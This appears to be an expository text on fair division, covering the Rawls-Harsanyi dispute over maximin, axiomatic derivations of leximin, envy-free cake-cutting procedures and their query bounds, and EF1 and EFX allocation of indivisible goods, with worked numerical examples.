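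The result depends on what the planner compares. Suppose the drug would give the healthier patient 40 more years and the cancer patient three months, and whoever goes without it dies at once. If the planner compares the years each patient has left, the lowest number is zero either way, and leximin gives the drug to the healthier patient. If she can hold a lottery and compares expected years, max-min fairness requires equal expectations, so the healthier patient gets the drug with a probability of only 0.6 percent. If she compares whole lives, the answer depends on how long and how well each patient has lived so far.

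Another of his cases doesn't have this ambiguity. A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. If the disabled person would still be the worst off, the difference principle requires the treatment, however many people miss out on higher education.

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that a government setting a health budget faces the same choice as the doctor, but with hundreds of thousands of patients, and that nobody has explained at what number of people moral principles should change.

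That reply would be good if the distinction concerned numbers, but the book separates rules under which people produce and earn things from the division of an existing stock, regardless of size. Rawls also assumes that everyone's physical and mental needs are within the normal range, which leaves questions of health care aside. Harsanyi's medical cases therefore count against using the difference principle to divide scarce treatments, a use Rawls never defended, but they don't refute the principle as he meant it.

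Rawls also considers the objection that whether the rich may justly gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases can't arise, because equal liberties, open opportunities and competition limit how far the incomes of rich and poor can move apart. Utilitarians make a similar reply when critics say their view could justify slavery, and Rawls concedes that both theories rely on general facts about society. A planner dividing a fixed stock can't use this reply, because nothing prevents one claimant's small gain from causing large losses for the others.

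Harsanyi adds that the difference principle would forbid saving for future generations, who will probably be richer. To avoid this, Rawls assumes that people in the original position care about their descendants, which Harsanyi calls ad hoc. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation in studies of taxation, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people. He also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought the two principles would rarely differ in practice, but that maximin would be unacceptable if they did.

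Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions. Rawls's choosers represent autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi's represent an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This seems right, because whether choosers in the original position should use probabilities depends on what the original position is supposed to represent. Experimenters have put people behind a veil of ignorance, but their choices can't settle which ideal is correct.

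### Leximin from axioms

Another defence of priority for the worst-off starts from conditions that a ranking of distributions should meet, rather than from an imagined choice, and shows that only leximin meets them. Leximin compares the lowest utilities first and moves on to the next-lowest only to break ties.

The key condition is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it for pairs of distributions that differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both. Under this condition, the distribution that gives the worse-off person more and the other person less is at least as good. The older Pigou-Dalton principle favors a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the loss and the gain are equal. Hammond equity drops this requirement, so the better-off person's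 loss can be any multiple of the worse-off person's gain.

The other two conditions are less controversial. Under strong Pareto, a distribution is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which person has which utility. Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that meets all three conditions, a result that goes back to Hammond's work in the 1970s.

An example shows how a condition about two people can determine what happens to many. Compare (1, 100, 100) with (2, 3, 3).

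1. By Hammond equity applied to the first two people, (1.2, 2.5, 100) is at least as good as (1, 100, 100).
2. By Hammond equity applied to the first and third, (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) is at least as good as (1.2, 2.5, 100).
3. By strong Pareto, (2, 3, 3) is better than (1.5, 2.5, 2.5), so it is also better than (1, 100, 100).

By repeating the second step, a planner could lower a million people from 100 to 3 each to raise one person from 1 to 2. Anyone who accepts the three conditions has to accept this, which is the most general form of Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority. The natural response is to reject Hammond equity, which already requires that priority when only two people are affected. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) derives leximin without Hammond equity, but it uses a strong restriction on adding up benefits across people, so anyone who thinks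 the number of people affected matters will reject that too.

Leximin rankings can also reverse abruptly. Leximin ranks (1, 5) above (1, 3), but it ranks (0.999, 5) below (1, 3). *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that no function can assign numbers to distributions in a way that reproduces the leximin order. Bare maximin has no such jumps, but it leaves ties that leximin breaks. Leximin also lets the planner ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect.

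### Filling up to a common level

When people want different amounts of a single good, a procedure called water-filling finds the max-min division. Suppose 10 units are to be divided among three people who want 2, 4 and 10 units. Each unit is worth 1 to its recipient until she has all she wants.

1. The planner raises everyone's share at the same rate until each has 2 units. This uses 6 units, and the first person has all she wants.
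2. The planner then divides the remaining 4 units equally between the other two, who end up with 4 each. The second person now has all he wants, and the stock is gone.

The three people get 2, 4 and 4 units. The third person can get more only if someone who has no more than she does gets less. Equal shares of 3.33 would waste 1.33 units on the first person. Under the utilitarian rule, this division is as good as one that gives all 10 units to the third person, because both satisfy 10 units of demand.

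The division is also envy-free, and nobody gains by exaggerating. If the first person claims to want 10 units, she gets 3.33 and can use only 2 of them.

But the procedure treats a unit as worth the same to everyone. If each unit is worth only half as much to the third person, equalising utilities gives the three people 2, 2.67 and 5.33 units. The second person, who still wants 4, then envies the third.

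### Whose unit counts?

The same thing happens to Ann and Ben when the planner changes Ben's scale by halving his original numbers to 3 and 2, while leaving Ann's at 8 and 2. Ben still gets all of B, and a fraction *t* of A moves to him until 8(1 − *t*) = 2 + 3*t*, which gives *t* = 6/11. Each now has a utility of 3.64. Ann values Ben's bundle at 8 × 6/11 + 2 = 6.36, so she envies him.

As before, rescaling doesn't affect the envy test. The efficient envy-free divisions are still those in which Ben gets B and between 1/6 and 3/8 of A, but the share of A he gets under maximin has moved from 2/7 to a value outside that range.

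Whether the larger transfer is fair depends on why Ben's numbers are lower. If he gets half as much out of everything, perhaps because of an illness, a max-min planner has a reason to compensate him. If he just uses a different scale, the larger transfer is arbitrary. He may also be lying to get a better bundle, since by his original values the new one is worth 7.27 to him and the old one was worth 5.71.

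In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining rule that removes the effect of scale, and Bertsimas and colleagues cite their work as another route to max-min fairness. The rule is that each party should get the same fraction of the most they could have got. For Ann and the new Ben, this is equivalent to normalising their utilities, so the rule again moves 2/7 of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule has an advantage over Nash's solution, because new options favorable to one party never make that party worse off. But as with normalising, the division would stay the same if an illness halved all of Ben's utilities.

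Max-min fairness needs less information than the utilitarian rule, because the planner must know who is worse off but not by how much. Suppose she squares everyone's original utilities. People who were equally well off still are, so the max-min division of A and B stays the same. The utilitarian planner, who used to give A to Ann and B to Ben, now gives both goods to one person, since 10² is more than 8² + 4².

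Harsanyi thinks we can in principle compare how well off different people are, because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If Ann had Ben's biology and life history, she would have his tastes, so comparing her well-being with his amounts to comparing two possible lives of her own. Harsanyi admits that we often know too little to do this accurately. Rawls's index of primary goods avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish between two people with the same income when one of them needs much more to live equally well.

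### Levelling down and priority

If equality is good in itself, it seems good in one respect to make the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. Suppose someone burns part of the managers' bonuses, so that they fall from 20 to the 14 that other staff get. Egalitarians can answer that this is bad overall because the managers lose, but they still have to call it good in one respect, and many people see nothing good in it at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

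Max-min fairness escapes the objection because it doesn't value equality for its own sake. Bare maximin ranks the two outcomes as equal, and leximin ranks the one with 14 and 20 higher. Ann and Ben end up with equal utilities only because moving A from one to the other can always help whoever has less. The envy test on its own is more vulnerable to the objection, since destroying everything removes all envy. This is a good reason to combine it with Pareto efficiency, as Varian did.

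Parfit proposed a middle position, the priority view. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, rather than compared with others, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. One version adds up the square roots of everyone's utilities, which places it between the utilitarian rule and max-min fairness. Take a change from (1, 16) to (4, 9), in which the worse-off person gains 3 and the other loses 7. The utilitarian rule rejects it and max-min fairness requires it. The square roots add up to 5 before and after, so this version of the priority view ranks the two outcomes equally, and it would reject the change if the gain were any smaller. Rawls says that a rule of this general kind may seem more plausible at first sight than the difference principle.

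Unlike max-min fairness, the priority view requires the planner to know where zero is on the scale of well-being. If we add 9 to everyone's utility in the example, the change is from (10, 25) to (13, 18). The gain and the loss are the same as before, but the sum of the square roots now falls from 8.16 to 7.85.

Earlier results, which *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto 2020) extends, assume that everyone's well-being is on one common scale with an arbitrary unit and zero point. They also assume that the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and a very weak form of concern for the worse-off, and that it ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect. The only rankings that meet these conditions are leximin and those that always prefer a larger total. Sakamoto finds several intermediate rankings by dropping the requirement to ignore unaffected people,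 including some that weight each person by their rank. Under these, how much a benefit to Ann counts can depend on how many people are worse off than she is.

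## Can a divisible good always be shared without envy?

A divisible good can always be shared without envy if people's values are additive and no single point of the good is worth anything on its own. A market with equal incomes produces such a division, but to find prices that clear the market, the planner needs detailed knowledge of what everyone wants. Ye and Bai (2026) note in *Cutting Down the Tower* that classical results in topology also prove that envy-free divisions exist, but give no efficient way to find one. Until the end of 2026, it was not known how many questions a planner must ask to find one.

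### Cakes and questions

The standard model of a divisible good is a cake, represented by the interval from 0 to 1, whose parts people value differently. The cake can represent a plot of land with a river at one end, or a day of broadcast time. Since a single point is worth nothing, a cut can produce a slice of any value up to that of the whole cake. A share may consist of several separate slices.

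Ann and Ben's two goods form a simple cake, with A on the left and B on the right, and two numbers describe how each person values it. On a general cake, a person's values can vary from point to point in any pattern, so the planner can't ask for a full description of them.

The planner can ask each person two kinds of question, which together form the Robertson–Webb model. In an evaluation query, she asks what a given interval is worth to the person. In a cut query, she gives a starting point and a value, and the person marks where a slice from that point reaches that value. To halve a slice by Ann's values, the planner asks Ann what the slice is worth, then asks her to mark where a piece from the start of the slice reaches half that value.

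A procedure's query count is the number of queries it may need for *n* people, not including the planner's own calculations. A query count of order *n*³ grows in proportion to *n*³, so doubling the number of people multiplies it by about eight.

### Two people

Two people can share a cake without envy if one cuts and the other chooses. Ann cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, Ben takes the one he prefers, and Ann gets the other. Ben doesn't envy Ann because he chose first, and Ann doesn't envy Ben because the pieces are worth the same to her. Four queries are enough: Ann's value for the whole cake, her cut at half of it, and Ben's value for each piece.

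On the cake made of A and B, the first 5/8 of A is worth half of the total to Ann. Ben values that piece at 3.75 and the rest at 6.25, so he takes the rest. Choosing is better than cutting here because an honest cutter gets exactly half by her own values and the chooser gets at least half by his.

### Three people

John Selfridge found a procedure for three people around 1960, and John Conway later found it independently. It goes as follows.

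1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Ben trims the piece he values most until it ties with his second favorite, and puts the trimmings aside. If two pieces already tie for first place, he trims nothing.
3. Cara takes the piece she likes best.
4. Ben takes the piece he prefers of the two that are left, but if the trimmed piece is one of them he must take it.
5. Ann takes the last piece.
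6. Of Ben and Cara, the one without the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts that he or she values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks a part first, Ann picks second, and the person who cut the trimmings gets the last part.

Suppose the whole cake is worth 12 to each of them, and that Ben has just trimmed the first piece.

| Person | First piece, after trimming | Trimmings | Second piece | Third piece |
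|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Cara takes the third piece, Ben has to take the trimmed one, and Ann gets the second. Cara envies nobody because she chooses first. Ben envies nobody because he had two favorites and Cara could take only one. Ann envies nobody because Ben or Cara always takes the trimmed piece, leaving her an untrimmed one, and she values no piece more than that.

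Cara then cuts the trimmings into three parts worth 2/3 each to her, so she doesn't mind which one she gets. Ben picks first, then Ann, then Cara. Ann doesn't envy Cara, because she picks before her. Ben may take a part that Ann would have liked better, but she doesn't envy him either, because even all the trimmings would only restore the first piece, which is worth 4 to her, the same as her own piece.

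Because values are additive, combining two envy-free divisions gives another envy-free division. The procedure uses at most five cuts: two by Ann, one by Ben, and two to divide the trimmings.

### Why more people are harder

One person dominates another when she values her own share above the other's by at least as much as she values all the cake still to be divided. Ann dominates Ben because she values her share at 1 more than his (4 − 3), and the trimmings are worth 1 to her. She would therefore not envy Ben even if he got all the trimmings.

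With four people, trimming can still divide part of the cake without envy. Gasarch's *Envy-Free Discrete Protocols* gives a version in which the first person cuts the cake into five pieces she values equally, the second trims up to two of them to make a three-way tie for best, and the third trims up to one to make a two-way tie for best. They then choose in reverse order, each taking a piece they trimmed if one is available. At most three pieces are trimmed, so the cutter gets an untrimmed piece, worth a fifth of the cake to her.

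If all four people take a turn as cutter, each dividing what the previous turn left over, everyone values the leftovers at no more than 4/5 of the cake. After ten such rounds, no one values the leftovers at more than 11 percent of the cake, but some cake may remain no matter how many rounds they complete.

In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a way to finish the division. In Gasarch's account for four people, Ann cuts the cake into 12 pieces that she values equally. If everyone agrees, each person takes three. Otherwise someone, say Ben, thinks two of the pieces are unequal, and he and Ann can use those two to produce small pieces such that each prefers their own to the other's. The group then divides the rest of the cake in rounds until Ann and Ben both value the leftovers at less than the smaller of the two margins by which they prefer their own pieces. Each then dominates the other,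 meaning that neither would envy the other even if the other got all the leftovers. Four people make only six pairs, so this happens at most six times. Once all the pairs who disagree dominate each other, the people who think the 12 pieces unequal drop out, and the others share the pieces equally.

The procedure always ends, but no one can say in advance how many rounds it will take. Shrinking the leftovers below the smaller margin can take 31 rounds if that margin is a thousandth of the cake and 62 if it is a millionth, and margins can be arbitrarily small.

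### From a tower to a polynomial

A procedure is bounded if the number of queries it makes has a limit that depends only on *n*. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, recalls that in 1990 three people in the field, himself included, thought no bounded procedure existed, and that two of them tried to prove it.

In *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol*, Aziz and Mackenzie (2016) found a bounded envy-free procedure for any number of people, which others had thought impossible. One person dominates another if she wouldn't envy him even if he got all the remaining cake. Once everyone outside a group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders keep what they have and leave, and the group divides the rest as a smaller problem. When somebody's margin over another piece is too small to be useful, the planner adds a sliver of cake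 to that piece so that he would accept it in exchange for his own, instead of trying to shrink the leftovers below that margin. Such exchanges can give other people large margins.

One piece can't go to two people, so Aziz and Mackenzie prepared an enormous number of partial divisions to keep the exchanges from conflicting. Their upper bound on the number of queries is a tower of six *n*'s (*n* to the power *n* to the power *n*, and so on). For *n* = 3, a tower of only four has about 3.6 trillion digits. The best lower bound at the time, which Ariel Procaccia had proved in 2009, was of order *n*².

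Sokolov reduced the limit to roughly *n* to the power 8*n*² in 2023. In September 2026 Ye and Bai reduced it to 2ⁿ times a polynomial by showing that a modest number of partial divisions is enough if the planner first discards those likely to cause conflicts. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) then gave a slightly less efficient procedure with a short, elementary proof.

These limits are still exponential. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave the first polynomial one in October, using a procedure that picks random points on the cake. Chance affects how long the procedure runs, but every division it returns is complete and exactly envy-free. The expected number of queries is about *n*³⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors.

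In November, Aziz's *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) removed the randomness and needed only order *n*⁶ log *n* queries. In each round, one person cuts the leftovers into *n* pieces that she values equally, and trimming gives everyone a piece without envy. If this doesn't lead to a new domination, the planner passes the new pieces around a cycle of people to create a useful margin, repairs any small envy with slivers of cake, and hands out enough of the leftovers to turn the margin into a domination. At most *n*² rounds need a repair, because there are fewer than *n*² pairs of people.

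The trimming step had required the most queries because the planner doesn't know in advance who should get which piece. Ten people can take ten pieces in 3,628,800 ways. Aziz's procedure uses the same queries to keep estimates for all of these, and tests the median estimates. Each failed test eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, so about 22 tests are enough. The proof checker Lean has verified Aziz's proof of the main theorem.

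### The exact cost

Around the start of December, Ye and ten other researchers, most of whom had worked on the problem that autumn, posted a paper on dividing a cake without envy. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) proves that a deterministic procedure, one that makes no random choices, can do this with on the order of *n*³ queries, and that no deterministic procedure can do better. Gasarch reports that the eleven used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, deliberately listed no human author, and plan a human-written version.

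The procedure settles each comparison between a person and a bundle. There are about *n*² comparisons, and each takes about *n* queries on average, for a total of about *n*³ queries. To settle them, the planner finds a price for each bundle such that everyone likes their own bundle at its price at least as well as any other bundle at its price. She then makes payments in slivers of cake. Where someone prefers their own bundle to another by some margin, the payments turn that margin into a permanent domination, so the comparison never comes up again.

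As dominations build up, the people split into smaller groups. The proof tracks the sum of the cubes of the group sizes, which for ten people starts at 1,000 and falls to 250 if they split into two groups of five. The queries counted against these decreases total at most order *n*³.

The lower bound holds even when everyone's values are smooth and almost uniform, and when shares may consist of any number of slices. The proof encodes a digit for each group of people in tiny shifts of value, and any correct deterministic procedure must make on the order of *n*² queries to a group before it can determine the digit. Cutting such a cake into equal lengths would leave almost no envy, so this many queries are needed only to eliminate envy completely.

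Randomised procedures might need fewer queries. Aziz cites a November result by Alireza Farhadi and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi that they need at least order *n*² queries. Order *n*³ is enough, because a planner can always use the deterministic procedure.

### What a cheap procedure leaves open

For ten people, ignoring constant factors, *n*³⁰ is a 1 followed by 30 zeros, *n*⁶ log *n* is a few million and *n*³ is 1,000. In principle, then, an envy-free division can be found with few queries, though it still takes many more than a proportional one, which needs order *n* log *n*. For a thousand people, a proportional division takes roughly ten thousand queries, while an envy-free one takes roughly a billion, or a million per person, and everyone has to answer exactly.

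Query counts also leave out calculation. Trying every assignment of the pieces requires no extra queries but could take a computer far too long for a large group. Mackenzie and Suzuki also prove a polynomial limit on the expected amount of calculation.

Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that no finite procedure can guarantee an envy-free division among three or more people if each must get a single connected piece. Such a division exists, but for some valuations the cuts have to fall at exact points that no finite list of questions can be sure to find. Connected pieces matter more for land than for broadcast time, because a farmer has little use for dozens of scattered strips.

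An envy-free division may also be inefficient. Suppose half of A lies at each end of Ann and Ben's cake, with B in the middle. Ann cuts through the middle of B, so she and Ben each get half of A and half of B. This is the wasteful division that gives them 5 each.

Lying can also help the cutter. If Ann knows Ben's values, she can get almost 6.67, as she did when sorting the goods into lots, by pretending that two unequal pieces are equal to her. But if she has misjudged him and he takes the piece she wanted, she is left with about 3.33. As Aziz and Mackenzie note in *A Bounded and Envy-Free Cake Cutting Algorithm*, an honest person never envies anyone under an envy-free procedure, whatever the others report. So Ben won't envy Ann if he is honest, but she can still take most of the gains.

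All of these procedures also require cutting a piece of exactly the right value, so they cannot help Ann and Ben divide a house and a car.

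## What can be promised when the goods cannot be split?

If Ann and Ben both want the same piano and cannot share it, whoever goes without it envies the other, so the only way to avoid envy is to give it to nobody. More goods don't always help, since no allocation of the house and the car was envy-free either. A planner can instead promise that any envy will be limited, or hold a lottery in which nobody prefers another person's chances to their own.

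### Envy up to one good

Suppose Ann values a car at 7, a bicycle at 5 and a lamp at 1. Ben has the car and the lamp, and Ann has the bicycle. She envies him because she values his goods at 8 and her own at 5. Without the car, Ben would have only the lamp and Ann would not envy him, so the allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1). Ben keeps the car, and its removal is only a way of measuring Ann's envy.

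The allocation is not envy-free up to any good (EFX), which requires Ann's envy to disappear whichever good we remove from Ben's share. If we remove the lamp, Ben still has the car, which Ann prefers to her bicycle. If Ann gets the lamp as well as the bicycle, she values her share at 6 and Ben's car at 7. She still envies him, but removing his only good leaves nothing to envy, so this allocation is EFX.

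Neither standard limits how much people can envy whoever receives a single very valuable good. If Ann valued the car at 700, both allocations would pass the same tests as before. EF1 is a much stronger guarantee when people divide a hundred books of similar value, because nobody's envy exceeds the value of about one book.

### Taking turns

When values are additive, people can reach an EF1 allocation by taking turns. They choose in a fixed order, each taking the good they value most among those left, and repeat the order until the goods run out.

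Suppose Ann chooses before Ben in each round. The good Ben takes was still available when she chose, so she values her own good from that round at least as much. Over all the rounds, she values her goods at least as much as his, so she doesn't envy him.

Ben may envy Ann, but not if we remove the first good she took. Her second good was still available when Ben chose his first, her third when he chose his second, and so on. He therefore values his bundle at least as much as the rest of hers. The same argument works for every pair of people, so the allocation is EF1.

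Both halves of the proof add up values round by round, so they fail when values are not additive. Suppose there are two left gloves, two right gloves and four trinkets. Ann values a pair of gloves at 10, an unmatched glove at 1 and a trinket at 2. Ben values every glove at 3 and every trinket at 1. If Ann always takes the good that adds most to what she has, she takes the four trinkets and Ben takes the four gloves. She values her trinkets at 8 and his gloves at 20. Even without one glove, his bundle is worth 11 to her, so the allocation is not EF1.

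### The envy-cycle procedure

In 2004, Richard Lipton and three co-authors published a procedure that works however people value the goods, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse.

1. The planner gives the next good to someone whom nobody envies.
2. If somebody envies each person, there must be a cycle, for example one in which Ann envies Ben, Ben envies Cara and Cara envies Ann. Each person in the cycle takes the bundle of the person they envy. The planner repeats this until there is someone whom nobody envies.
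3. The planner goes back to the first step until no goods are left.

The allocation is EF1 throughout. Nobody envied the recipient before the latest good arrived, so removing that good eliminates any new envy. The exchanges in step 2 preserve EF1 because they move whole bundles without changing them and leave nobody with a bundle they like less. The exchanges must stop, because each one makes some people better off and there are only finitely many ways to assign the bundles.

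The result can be wasteful. If the planner hands out the trinkets first and then left and right gloves alternately, Ann can end up with two trinkets and both left gloves, and Ben with two trinkets and both right gloves. Neither envies the other, but if they traded a left glove for a right one, the value of Ann's share to her would rise from 6 to 14 and Ben would lose nothing.

### Fair and efficient at once

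With additive values, the Nash rule avoids this waste by choosing an allocation with the largest product of utilities. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2016 that such an allocation is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. It is efficient because any change that helped someone without hurting anyone else would raise the product.

To see why it is EF1, suppose Ann would still envy Ben after the removal of any one of his goods. Let *U* be her utility and *V* her value for his bundle. Of the goods in his bundle that she values, consider the one for which the ratio of Ben's value to hers is lowest, and let *a* be its value to her. This ratio is no higher than the ratio for the whole bundle, so if Ben gives her the good, he loses at most a fraction *a*/*V* of his utility. Hers grows by a fraction *a*/*U*. The product is therefore multiplied by at least

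(1 − *a*/*V*)(1 + *a*/*U*) = 1 + *a*(*V* − *U* − *a*)/(*UV*).

Ann would envy Ben even without this good, so *V* − *a* is greater than *U* and the factor is greater than 1. The original product was therefore not the largest.

If there are too few goods for everyone to get something, the product of people's utilities is zero however the goods are divided. The rule then gives a positive utility to as many people as possible and maximises the product of their utilities.

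Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether EF1 and Pareto efficiency are always compatible when values are submodular, meaning that a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Two papers from July 2026 show that the two are not always compatible. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) uses an example with two people and eight goods, three of type A and five of type B. In one version, any four goods are worth at least 3 to either person, and no bundle is worth more than 3.6.

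Only allocations that give each person four goods are EF1. In one of these, the first person gets four B goods, and the utilities are 3.3 and 3.5. If she got one A good and two B goods instead, both people would gain, with utilities of 3.4 and 3.6. But this allocation is not EF1, because the other person would have five goods, and the first person would value any four of them at 3.5, more than her own 3.4.

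In the worst version of this example, both people could gain at least 4 percent over any EF1 allocation. When values are only subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, the potential gain for two people can come close to 41 percent. The other paper, *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026), finds that the two standards can conflict with only six goods, but notes that they are compatible when everyone has the same submodular values.

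### Does an EFX allocation always exist?

Caragiannis and colleagues also introduced EFX in their 2016 paper, but could not determine whether an EFX allocation always exists. In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026), Caragiannis calls EFX "the property that we have that is closest to fairness". According to the University of Illinois' *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness* (2026), more than 1,000 papers have explored it.

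Two people can use a version of cut-and-choose. Ann sorts the goods into two bundles so that the less valuable one is worth as much as possible to her, and Ben chooses a bundle. Ben does not envy Ann. Ann may envy Ben, but her envy would disappear if any one good she values were removed from his bundle. Otherwise, she could have moved that good to the other bundle and made both worth more to her than the one she got, but she had already made the less valuable bundle worth as much as possible.

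With three people, moving goods between two bundles can also make the third person envious. In *EFX Exists for Three Agents*, Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn (2020) proved that an EFX allocation still always exists when values are additive, and gave a procedure for finding one.

#### A counterexample with eight goods

An EFX division may not exist for three people when values are not additive. Early in 2026, a group of researchers found a counterexample by computer. For a given number of people and goods, they wrote a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a counterexample exists, then gave it to a program that solves such formulas. The program showed that no counterexample exists with three people and seven goods, and its proof led the group to one with eight goods. This counterexample consisted of three rankings of all 256 possible bundles, so checking it by hand was impractical. In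 May, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) published a compact counterexample in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*.

The two teams then wrote a joint paper, *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026), which gives a short proof by hand. There are two goods each of types A, B and C, plus one good *x* and one good *y*. The three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, are matched with types A, B and C respectively. Any good on its own is worth 1 to everyone, and pairs have the following values.

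| Pair | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and *y* | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B and *y* | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C and *y* | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B and C | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A and *x* | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B and *x* | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C and *x* | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Any other pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a larger bundle is worth as much as the best pair in it, there is only one EFX allocation, apart from versions that relabel the people and their types. In it, Ann gets A and *y*, Ben gets B, both Cs and *x*, and Cara gets A and B.

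The researchers then changed one kind of value, so that to each person, any bundle containing *x* and one good of each of the other two people's types is worth 7. Removing one C from Ben's bundle leaves B, C and *x*, which Ann values at 7. She values her own pair at 6, so the allocation is no longer EFX.

The change doesn't create a new EFX allocation. There is only one *x*, so at most one person can have such a bundle. Suppose Ann has B, C and *x*. To avoid too much envy, Ben then needs A and C, and Cara needs A and B. Whoever gets the remaining good, *y*, also has a B that Ben doesn't have or a C that Cara doesn't have. Ben or Cara then sees a pair worth 6 in a bundle of at least three goods, while their own pair is worth only 5.

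Three people can always divide seven or fewer goods in an EFX way, so eight is the smallest number of goods at which EFX can fail for them. With more than three people, EFX can fail when there are at least five more goods than people. But earlier work shows that three people can always get an EFX allocation if they may leave one good out.

The example doesn't depend on unusual values, because EFX depends only on how each person ranks bundles, and Akrami and colleagues show that submodular values can produce essentially the same rankings. In their version, each good covers some features, and a bundle's value is the total weight of the features it covers.

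#### How close can a planner get?

An allocation is α-EFX if everyone values their own bundle at least α times as much as any other person's bundle with any one good removed. A guarantee of 0.5 is achievable for both subadditive and submodular values. Akrami and colleagues show that no planner can guarantee more than 0.891 for subadditive values or 0.958 for submodular ones, so a wide gap remains between what is achievable and what has been ruled out. For general values, no positive guarantee is possible.

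#### Additive goods

Nobody knows whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more people with additive values. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the cases in which one was known to exist as of November 30. These include four people with at most nine goods, and any number of people who have at most three different sets of values among them. A planner can also guarantee 0.618-EFX to any number of people.

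Their own theorem helps explain why the three-person case is easier with additive values. It implies that in any three-person counterexample, every two people disagree about how to split some set of goods into two bundles. One person prefers either bundle from one split to either bundle from another, and the other person has the opposite preference. This is impossible with additive values, because a person's values for the two bundles add up to the same total in every split.

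He and Tao (2026) settled the corresponding question for unwanted tasks in *EFX for Additive Chores*, showing that an EFX allocation may not exist for four or more people. For tasks, EFX means that a person's envy disappears when she drops any one of her own tasks. In their example, four people divide 13 tasks. Each of three large tasks is a burden of 20 to everyone. Each of five small tasks is a burden of 1 to the first two people and 7 to the other two, and for the last five tasks these burdens are reversed.

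He and Tao show that nobody can have two large tasks, so three people have one each. Suppose the first person has none. She must then have at least three small tasks of each kind, which cost her at least 23 even after she drops the cheapest. At most four small tasks are left for the other three people, too few to make each of their bundles cost 23 or more by her values, so she still envies at least one of them.

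Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations*, which asks AI models to find a counterexample with additive goods, treats this result as some evidence that one exists. The evidence is weak, because the counterexample for tasks needs only two different sets of values, while an EFX allocation of goods exists even with three.

EFX can also conflict with efficiency. In *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026) describe a known example with two people and three goods. Both people value the first good at 2, and each values a different one of the remaining goods at 1 and the other at 0. The strict version of EFX, which tests for envy after removing any good, even a worthless one, requires one person to get the first good and the other to get the remaining two. The second person then holds a good that is useless to her but valuable to the first. The original version of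 EFX ignores worthless goods, so it avoids the problem.

Mahabadi and colleagues then give an example with four people and eight goods in which everyone values every good, yet no allocation is both EFX and Pareto efficient. Two of the goods are worth 6 or 7 to everyone, and the other six are worth at most 3 each. EFX requires that whoever gets a large good gets nothing else, because others would envy them for the large good alone. In one EFX allocation the utilities are 7, 7, 8 and 6, and a trade could raise the second to 8 without lowering the others. But the trade would break EFX by giving the third person a large good and a small one, since the fourth would prefer the large good alone to her own bundle.

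Mahabadi and colleagues ask whether people would prefer EFX or the simple Nash rule, which guarantees EF1 and efficiency. When values are additive, the Nash rule seems the better default, since planners know it always gives an allocation with both properties.

### When each person gets at most one unit

Most treatment programmes give each person one place or none. If we remove the one place a person has, there is nothing left to envy, so every allocation is both EF1 and EFX. With 100 doses for 1,000 patients, a planner can choose the sickest patients, the first to arrive or her own friends, and the result passes both tests. The maximin share doesn't rule out any of these choices either, because it is zero for everyone when there are fewer doses than people.

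Pareto efficiency rules out very little, since any allocation is efficient if all 100 doses go to people who benefit from them. The Nash rule does choose among these allocations. Because 900 people get nothing, it maximises the product of the benefits to the 100 who get a dose, so it treats the people whose benefits are assigned the highest numbers. Tripling one person's numbers can then change who gets treated, so the rule no longer has its main advantage of being unaffected by such rescaling.

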